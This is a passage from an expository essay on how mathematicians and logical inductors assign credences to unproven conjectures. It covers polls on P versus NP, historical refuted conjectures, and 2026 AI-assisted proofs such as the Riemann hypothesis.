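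Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists, and takes longer and longer to run as its input grows. Running the program on any one input proves that the output for that input is 0, 1 or 2. The claims about individual inputs are easy to write down, so a logical inductor learns to give the nth claim a credence close to 1 by day n, however long the nth run takes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced formulas without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

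A logical inductor also achieves a form of calibration, the match between credences and how often the statements turn out true. This applies to any sequence of statements that is easy to list and that the axioms can prove or disprove. If infinitely many statements in the sequence have a price near 80 cents, and the proportion of true statements among those converges, it converges to about 80%.

However, the proportion may never settle. Suppose statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and one unpredictable digit for each block determines whether its statements are all true or all false. Then 50 cents is a sensible price for every statement, but after a block of a billion true ones the reasoner will look badly calibrated.

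By the self-trust theorem, a logical inductor comes to trust its future credences. Suppose one asks it how probable φ is given that it will later consider φ more than 95% likely. In the long run, it will answer at least about 95%, even if φ looks improbable now. Mathematicians trust their own future reasoning in a similar way.

A logical inductor's prices also never converge to certainty without a proof. Suppose the axioms cannot refute a statement, but its price keeps sinking towards zero. A trader with one dollar can buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. It spends no more than its dollar but collects an unlimited number of shares, each of which might be worth $1. The price must therefore stop somewhere above zero. By the same reasoning, the price of an unprovable statement cannot approach $1.

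### No number for the twin prime conjecture

All these guarantees are about the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on finitely many days, for example by setting every price to zero on day 23. The definition therefore allows any credence on any particular day, so a logical inductor could give the twin prime conjecture a credence of 0.01 or 0.99 today.

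The theory therefore does not determine how much Zhang's theorem on prime gaps should raise one's credence in the twin prime conjecture, which is the question that opens *Logical Induction*. The paper describes a reasoner who fills in one column of a large spreadsheet each day and who might revise her entry for the twin prime conjecture after learning of such a theorem. But the definition does not fix the size, or even the direction, of that revision.

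The logical induction algorithm would produce a definite probability for a conjecture if anyone could run it for long enough, but that probability would depend on arbitrary choices, such as the order in which the program lists the traders. Two logical inductors can be given the same theorems and still assign different probabilities to any open conjecture on any given day. Jaynes's rules were meant to prevent such differences.

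No program can calculate, for every theorem, how long to wait until its price stays above a chosen level below $1. Anyone with such a program could use it to decide which statements are theorems, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that this is impossible.

### Why seeing every case is not enough

In 1964 Gaifman proposed a natural condition on credences in universal statements such as Goldbach's conjecture. As a reasoner confirms more cases, in an order that would eventually reach every case, its credence in the statement should approach 1.

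Logical inductors do not satisfy this condition. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable. The list of theorems will eventually include every case of the conjecture, but never the conjecture itself. The axioms still allow the conjecture to fail for some "non-standard number", an object that obeys the axioms but is larger than every ordinary whole number. Shares in the conjecture's negation could therefore still be worth $1, so if their price sank to zero, a trader could exploit the market by buying them.

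A logical inductor does become confident about finite ranges. For any computable sequence of numbers, however fast it grows, the inductor learns to be nearly certain by day n that the conjecture has no counterexample below the nth number. Its credence in the whole conjecture still settles somewhere below 1.

A better algorithm would not remove this conflict. Sawin and Demski showed that any computable method that is even weakly coherent and comes to believe every true universal statement will also come to disbelieve some true statements at the next level of complexity. The twin prime conjecture is at that level, since it claims that for every number there exists a larger pair of twin primes. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman's condition and kept computability, coherence in the limit and the rule against certainty without proof.

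This makes logical inductors more cautious than many mathematicians, but the caution is somewhat artificial. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, a finite calculation would refute it, so a proof that the axioms cannot settle it would also show that it is true. If the conjecture is unprovable, the remaining doubt is about non-standard numbers, which number theorists don't have in mind when they ask whether it holds.

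### The manipulable mathematician

Demski also studied Bayesian reasoners that start with a computable prior and update on each theorem they see. He showed that someone can push such a reasoner's credence in an open conjecture up and down as often as they like, just by choosing which theorems the reasoner sees.

Suppose the reasoner gives a conjecture A a credence of 0.5. The manipulator looks for a statement B that follows from A but that the reasoner considers at most 50% likely given A. He then proves that A implies B. This rules out the possibility that A is true and B false, which accounted for at least half of A's probability. The credence in A falls to at most 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or one third. Further such theorems can lower it to one fifth, then one ninth. To raise it again, the manipulator does the same with the negation of A.

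He can always find a suitable B. If he couldn't, a program could separate the consequences of A from the statements that A refutes by checking which ones the reasoner considers more than 50% likely given A. A strengthened form of Gödel's theorem rules out any such program.

Sam Eisenstat, another MIRI researcher, then built a prior that resists this manipulation. It treats the theorems a reasoner sees as random draws from a fixed distribution over sentences, skipping any sentence that contradicts earlier ones. If nothing so far contradicts A, A always has some fixed chance of being drawn next, so the credence in A can't fall below that chance. The chance of drawing A's negation sets an upper limit in the same way.

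Logical inductors avoid endless manipulation in a different way. If the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy a share at the low price, sell it at the high one and repeat this forever. The price of every statement must therefore converge, whatever order a computable deductive process lists its theorems in. But the price can still swing a finite number of times, and a person who consults the market during one of those swings would be misled.

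### Efficiency, attention and old evidence

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is far too slow to use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor of 1964, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. Nobody can run that predictor either, but the idea of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in machine learning. They hope that markets of traders will similarly inspire practical methods, and suggest testing very simple traders in a limited domain and using standard optimisation to find approximately stable prices.

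Nobody can direct a logical inductor to concentrate on a particular question, as a mathematician can concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture. *Logical Induction* tentatively suggests a separate program that would decide how to spend its own computing time and consult a logical inductor about which other mathematical facts are likely to be relevant.

Corfield pressed this point in the discussion below Yuan's article, suggesting that the source of a mathematician's reasoned belief was one of the most interesting parts of the subject. He quoted the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, which is about three-dimensional spaces. According to Morgan, experts had no consensus on it until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that included it. Thurston's evidence for the broader conjecture had no direct bearing on Poincaré's, but it led experts to believe both.

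Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, replied that a logical inductor will learn any analogy between two sequences of statements that an efficient program can list. If mathematicians make their creative leaps by a procedure that an efficient program could imitate, some trader will use that procedure, and the prices will become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' judgments. Another participant, Mike Shulman, doubted that many real analogies take the form of matching lists, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. Benson-Tilsen's argument also doesn't explain the procedure, since it guarantees only that some program in an endless list works. Yuan considered this acceptable because the theory is about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power should reason, and how people find analogies is a question for cognitive science.

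The problem of old evidence is that Bayes' theorem leaves the credence in a new theory unchanged if the evidence already has a probability of 1, even though known facts can support a theory that explains them. For example, astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it, and they rightly counted this in the theory's favour.

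Corfield's solution is that the scientist learns a new logical fact, which is that the theory accounts for the evidence. He gives the example of someone who is 50% sure of a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off. The person already knows the area of a flat ring, and a friend points out that the formula gives this area when the height is zero. If there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong and would still pass this test, the person's credence in it rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

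Garrabrant and colleagues claim only a weak solution to the problem of old evidence. A logical inductor gets better at finding patterns in theorems it has already seen, so old theorems can support new patterns. But it finds those patterns by going through every efficient program in turn, which explains little about how Einstein came up with his theory. In the shorter version of their paper, they add that how their algorithm updates its credences is "not very transparent".

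### Assessments from outside

Some outside readers were enthusiastic. Yuan hoped the theory would clarify informal probabilistic arguments about difficult conjectures, though he called this hope very speculative.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) include more sceptical views of a paper on a related topic, formal systems that reason about their own proofs. An external reviewer called the paper's results an important milestone, but two internal reviewers doubted that the results would matter for AI safety, because they expected practical AI systems to rely on heuristics rather than formal proof.

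One of the internal reviewers also thought problems of self-reference would probably disappear for reasoners that judge their own reliability from evidence, as people do. This is a weaker objection to logical induction, since a logical inductor learns from experience to trust its axioms and its own future credences. The doubt about formal logic applies more directly, because the theory assigns credences only to sentences in a formal language.

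Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, call logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty, but they identify three limits:

- It makes too little use of the logical structure of "for every" and "there exists", so it does not connect a general statement with its cases as closely as ordinary probability theory does.
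- It takes a formal theory as given and does not explain why anyone should trust that theory. They would prefer an account in which formal theories earn trust by making money on the market.
- It is hard to extend beyond formal logic.

Their alternative is a market in which traders bet on a game between a verifier and a falsifier. For Goldbach's conjecture, the falsifier names any finite set of even numbers, and the verifier wins $1 if every number in the set above 2 is a sum of two primes. The price then reflects how likely traders think it is that an opponent can find a counterexample. For more complicated statements, the price need not match anyone's credence that the statement is true, because winning also depends on whether the players can find the right moves.

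## How reliable are mathematicians' guesses?

A logical inductor is well calibrated in the long run, at least for statements that the axioms can settle. Testing whether mathematicians are too would require a long list of their stated credences and whether each statement was later proved or disproved. But mathematicians have rarely written their credences down. Some of the best records of their opinions are polls about P≠NP, which is still open, so those opinions can't yet be checked.

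### Polls on P versus NP

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has asked his colleagues three times whether P equals NP. Gasarch (2002), *The P=?NP Poll*, reports the first results, and Gasarch (2019), *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, compares all three polls.

| Poll | How people took part | Respondents | P≠NP | P=NP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Newsgroups, email and the staff of a computer science newsletter | 100 | 61 (61%) | 9 (9%) |
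| 2012 | Email and appeals on blogs | 152 | 126 (83%) | 12 (8%) |
| 2019 | Online form with a yes-or-no question | 124 | 109 (88%) | 15 (12%) |

Most of the increase in support for P≠NP comes from people who had previously not taken a side, although the blog post *Guess Which Way?* (2024) says these figures show growing confidence that P≠NP. In 2002, 22 respondents offered no opinion and another eight gave answers such as "it depends on the model". In 2019 the form offered only "yes" and "no". Among people who chose a side, the share for P≠NP hardly changed, at 87% in 2002, 91% in 2012 and 88% in 2019.

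Gasarch's blog post *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now* (2019) gives the latest figure as "about 80%", without explanation. He may have been thinking of another question in the same poll, which he put only to people who believed that P≠NP. It asked them to imagine that three eminent experts had told them the problem was settled, but not which way, and to guess the answer. Of the 89 people who responded, 72 (about 80%) stuck with P≠NP and 17 switched.

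Gasarch was surprised that so few switched, and said he would have. If P equals NP, someone could find a clever algorithm tomorrow, but a proof of P≠NP seems far away. Suppose your credence in P≠NP is 0.98, but you think a solution this year is 50 times as likely if P equals NP. Learning that the problem has been solved this year should then lower your credence to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.02 × 50), or about 0.49.

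Gasarch also looked separately at respondents he knew to have thought seriously about the problem. He reports that 99% of them chose P≠NP, against 87% of the others. These figures are consistent with the overall 88% only if the first group had about fifteen people at most, and 99% is not a possible result in a group that small. The figure is best read as meaning that practically all of a few people Gasarch selected chose P≠NP.

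The share of respondents who voted for a claim doesn't measure how confident they were in it. If every respondent had a credence of only 0.6 in P≠NP, 100% would have voted for it. Still, the votes were more evenly divided on questions that researchers consider less certain. Only 65% thought that no fast method exists for factoring large numbers into primes, a claim that Gowers says mathematicians regard as merely probable.

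### Two people put numbers on e + π

Scott Aaronson is one of the few researchers who have publicly stated their odds. In the comments on his blog post *Incompleteness ex machina* (2018), he put the probability that P≠NP at about 98% and the probability that e + π is irrational at 99.99999%. He added that even a proof of the second claim would hardly make him more confident, because it might contain an unnoticed error.

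Joshua Zelinsky, a mathematician who works closer to this question, replied that he was perhaps 99% confident that e + π is irrational, since nothing terrible would happen elsewhere in mathematics if it turned out to be rational. Aaronson answered that at most one of the numbers e + π, e + 2π, e + 3π and so on can be rational, because the difference between any two of them is a nonzero multiple of π, which is irrational. He saw no reason why the exception, if there is one, should be e + π.

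Zelinsky found this a strong argument but wasn't sure how much it should change his view. Aaronson lowered his figure to 99.99%, reasoning that he would probably get at least one of 10,000 equally obvious questions wrong. One comment had increased his doubt a thousandfold, which suggests that the extra nines in his first answer meant little.

Zelinsky also suspected that people are often more confident about big conjectures in neighbouring fields than about those in their own. Aaronson's figures fit this pattern, since P≠NP is in his field and the conjecture about e + π is not, but two answers from one person can't establish it.

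### The Riemann hypothesis becomes a theorem

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of papers in which one of its models solved open problems. One paper proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Before that, mathematicians had not been able to rule out zeros in any vertical strip of fixed width between 0 and 1. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without proving the Riemann hypothesis.

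About six weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. In his announcement, which appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he guided the work towards a promising analogy and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end.

The argument is derived from Sergei Stepanov's proof of the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's method relies on functions that vanish several times at the same point, which have no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating the method with a very long chain of constructions called theta lifts. The analogue was therefore close enough to lead to a proof, although some experts had thought it too distant to matter much.

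Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in his code is exactly the one in Mathlib.
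- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, remembers the hypothesis as something that "everyone believed was true". Odlyzko was an exception, but the majority was right. The proof is only weak evidence of the majority's good judgment. It favours a forecaster who gave the hypothesis a credence of 0.9 over one who gave it 0.5 by a factor of only 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. A refutation would have favoured the second forecaster by a factor of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

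High credences are even harder to tell apart. Each true conjecture favours a forecaster who says 0.99 over one who says 0.9 by a factor of just 1.1, so 32 independent conjectures would all have to be true to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. About 300 would have to be true to favour Aaronson's 99.99% over Zelinsky's 99% by the same ratio.

### When the evidence misled

Littlewood refuted the belief that li(x), a smooth estimate of the number of primes below x, always exceeds the true count. The belief looked safe because li(x) approximates a count that includes each prime once, each square of a prime as half a prime, each cube as a third, and so on, so it tends to exceed the number of primes by about √x / log x. The zeros of the zeta function add oscillating terms of roughly the same size to the difference, but these usually cancel each other enough to keep li(x) larger. On rare occasions,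 enough of them reinforce one another to make it smaller. Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated in 1994 that, on a logarithmic scale, the number of primes exceeds li(x) for only about one number in four million, assuming the Riemann hypothesis and a further conjecture about the zeta function's zeros.

A lead of the same type misled Pólya himself. In 1919 he proposed that at least half of the whole numbers up to any limit above 1 have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Brian Haselgrove disproved this in 1958. The claim first fails at 906,150,257.

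The Mertens conjecture, from the late nineteenth century, concerns a running total over the whole numbers that no square larger than 1 divides. Each such number adds 1 to the total if it has an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number. According to the conjecture, the total up to x stays between −√x and √x for every x above 1. This would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, and computers confirmed it for billions of numbers. In 1985 Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved the conjecture false without finding a specific x where it fails.

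In this case the random model predicted better than the computations. If the additions and subtractions came from coin flips, the total would eventually exceed any fixed multiple of √x. Number theorists expect the real total to do so too, but extraordinarily slowly, with the excess growing like a power of log log log x. Even for x = 10¹⁰⁰, log log log x is only about 1.7. Specialists also had another reason to doubt the conjecture, because Albert Ingham had shown in 1942 that it would force unlikely relationships among the zeros of the zeta function. So the refutation is stronger evidence against trusting checked cases than against trusting expert opinion. It also helps explain why Odlyzko was so unimpressed by trillions of zeros on the line.

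### Euler's two guesses

Euler made one guess that still looks right and another that was wrong. In 1742 he called Goldbach's conjecture "a completely certain theorem", although he could not prove it. In 1769 he proposed that, for positive whole numbers, a fourth power is never the sum of three fourth powers, a fifth power is never the sum of four fifth powers, and so on. He was generalizing from the fact that no cube is the sum of two cubes.

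Euler conjectured that, for n greater than 2, at least n positive nth powers are needed to sum to another nth power. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted this in 1966 with 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, and Noam Elkies later found a counterexample for fourth powers. Quanta Magazine (2019) presents the fourth-power case as a warning that evidence can easily fool people, because the first counterexample involved 30-digit numbers.

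But a simple heuristic argument, of the kind that supports Goldbach's conjecture, would have predicted counterexamples. For a given number z, a counterexample is a set of three smaller numbers whose fourth powers add up to z⁴. There are about z³/6 ways to choose the three numbers, and the sums of their fourth powers are spread over a range proportional to z⁴. If the sums fall at random, the average number of solutions for each z is about 1/(10z). Adding this up for every z below some limit Z gives about (log Z)/10.

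That total grows without limit, so solutions should exist. It also grows so slowly that the first one should not turn up until z is in the tens of thousands. The smallest actual solution is

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

The rough estimate ignores divisibility patterns, so an error of this size is unsurprising. Even if Euler was wrong, one should have expected a long search without a counterexample.

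The same reasoning gives the opposite answer for Goldbach's conjecture. An even number just beyond the limit of the computer checks should be a sum of two primes in more than 10¹⁵ ways. The chance that it is not a sum of two primes at all is around e^(−10¹⁵). This chance shrinks so fast for larger numbers that the total over all of them is still practically zero.

The method also supports Fermat's last theorem, that no nth power is the sum of two nth powers, when n is at least 4. The expected number of solutions for each z is then at most about 1/z². These add up to a finite total, and little of it remains once the small cases have been checked by hand or computer. For cubes, however, the expected number is proportional to 1/z, which gives an infinite total, so the method predicts solutions that do not exist. The equation for cubes defines an elliptic curve, and the random model ignores this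 special structure. A mathematician who followed the heuristic would have been right about Euler's fourth and fifth powers and, as far as anyone knows, Goldbach's conjecture, but wrong about cubes.

### Two refutations in 2026

In 1996, Christopher Heil, Jayakumar Ramanathan and Pankaj Topiwala proposed the HRT conjecture, which says that a copy of a signal shifted in time and frequency is never a combination of finitely many other such copies. Peter Linnell proved it for shifts that lie on a regular grid, but the general claim is false. *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (Tao, 2026) explains why. Proofs of special cases had again made a false conjecture seem more likely to be true.

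The invariant subspace problem had been open for decades. A square matrix of complex numbers always has an eigenvector, so it maps the line through that vector into itself. The problem is whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions, that is, whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space.

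On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem that an internal Claude model had found. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports an independent rebuild of the formal proof, which passed three proof checkers. The audit also confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces. Earlier counterexamples by Per Enflo and Charles Read were in Banach spaces, a wider class with less geometric structure.

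Experts had reasons to lean either way. The Banach-space examples suggested that a counterexample might exist in Hilbert spaces too, but mathematicians had also proved that large classes of operators do have invariant subspaces. In 2023 Enflo himself posted a manuscript that argued for a positive answer in Hilbert spaces. So at least one leading expert guessed wrong. But experts were never as sure of the answer as they are of Goldbach's conjecture, so the outcome is only weak evidence about conjectures on which almost everyone agrees.

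### Why there is no clean success rate

Counting these successes and failures would not show how often mathematicians guess correctly. People remember the li(x) and Mertens stories because they are surprising, and the Riemann hypothesis because it has gone unproved for so long. A conjecture that someone proved or refuted within a week is unlikely to be counted.

Settled conjectures are also a biased sample, because proofs and refutations are not equally easy to find. Suppose 90 of 100 conjectures are true, and over a century mathematicians prove a tenth of the true ones and refute half of the false ones. Nine of the 14 settled conjectures will be true, a success rate of 64%, even though 90% was the right credence. The bias can run the other way when refutations are harder to find than proofs. A counterexample to Euler's conjecture fits on one line, but the first number at which li(x) falls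 below the number of primes up to x is far too large to reach by counting.

AI could produce a less selective sample by working through long lists of problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the October release reported results on 372 of them. According to Leech and colleagues, 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Of the 372 results, 78 (21%) were counterexamples. The other 79% did not all confirm conjectures, because they include general arguments that disprove a statement without giving a specific counterexample. More than 3,600 problems remained unsolved, and they may differ from those with reported results.

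Even an exact count of proofs and refutations would not show how well calibrated specialists were without a record of what they expected. If someone had collected their credences on all 4,000 problems beforehand, the release would have provided hundreds of outcomes to check them against.

### Forecasts of when, not whether

The forecasts that Mowshowitz collected from before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are about when it would be solved. Just before the announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus was for a solution in about 2035. In July it had been for the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many participants don't keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a solution somewhat earlier than the site showed, but still well after 2026.

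Claude also did badly. It put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It recognised afterwards that its biggest mistake was failing to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

Some computer scientists have made the opposite error about P versus NP, expecting a solution too soon. In Gasarch's first poll, 17 of the 79 people who guessed when the question would be settled chose a date before 2020. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the price of a bet that P versus NP would be solved before 2028 rose within a week from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction, although he thinks the earlier price was too low.

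None of these forecasts measures credence in the conjecture. Someone who expected a proof in 2035 might have been almost certain that the Riemann hypothesis was true. A market on whether a conjecture is true would have a related problem, because it could pay out only after someone settled the question. If it refunded everyone when no answer came by a deadline, the price would reflect the probability that the conjecture is true given that someone settles it in time. For P≠NP, that probability could be far below people's current credence, as Gasarch's 3 a.m. question illustrates.
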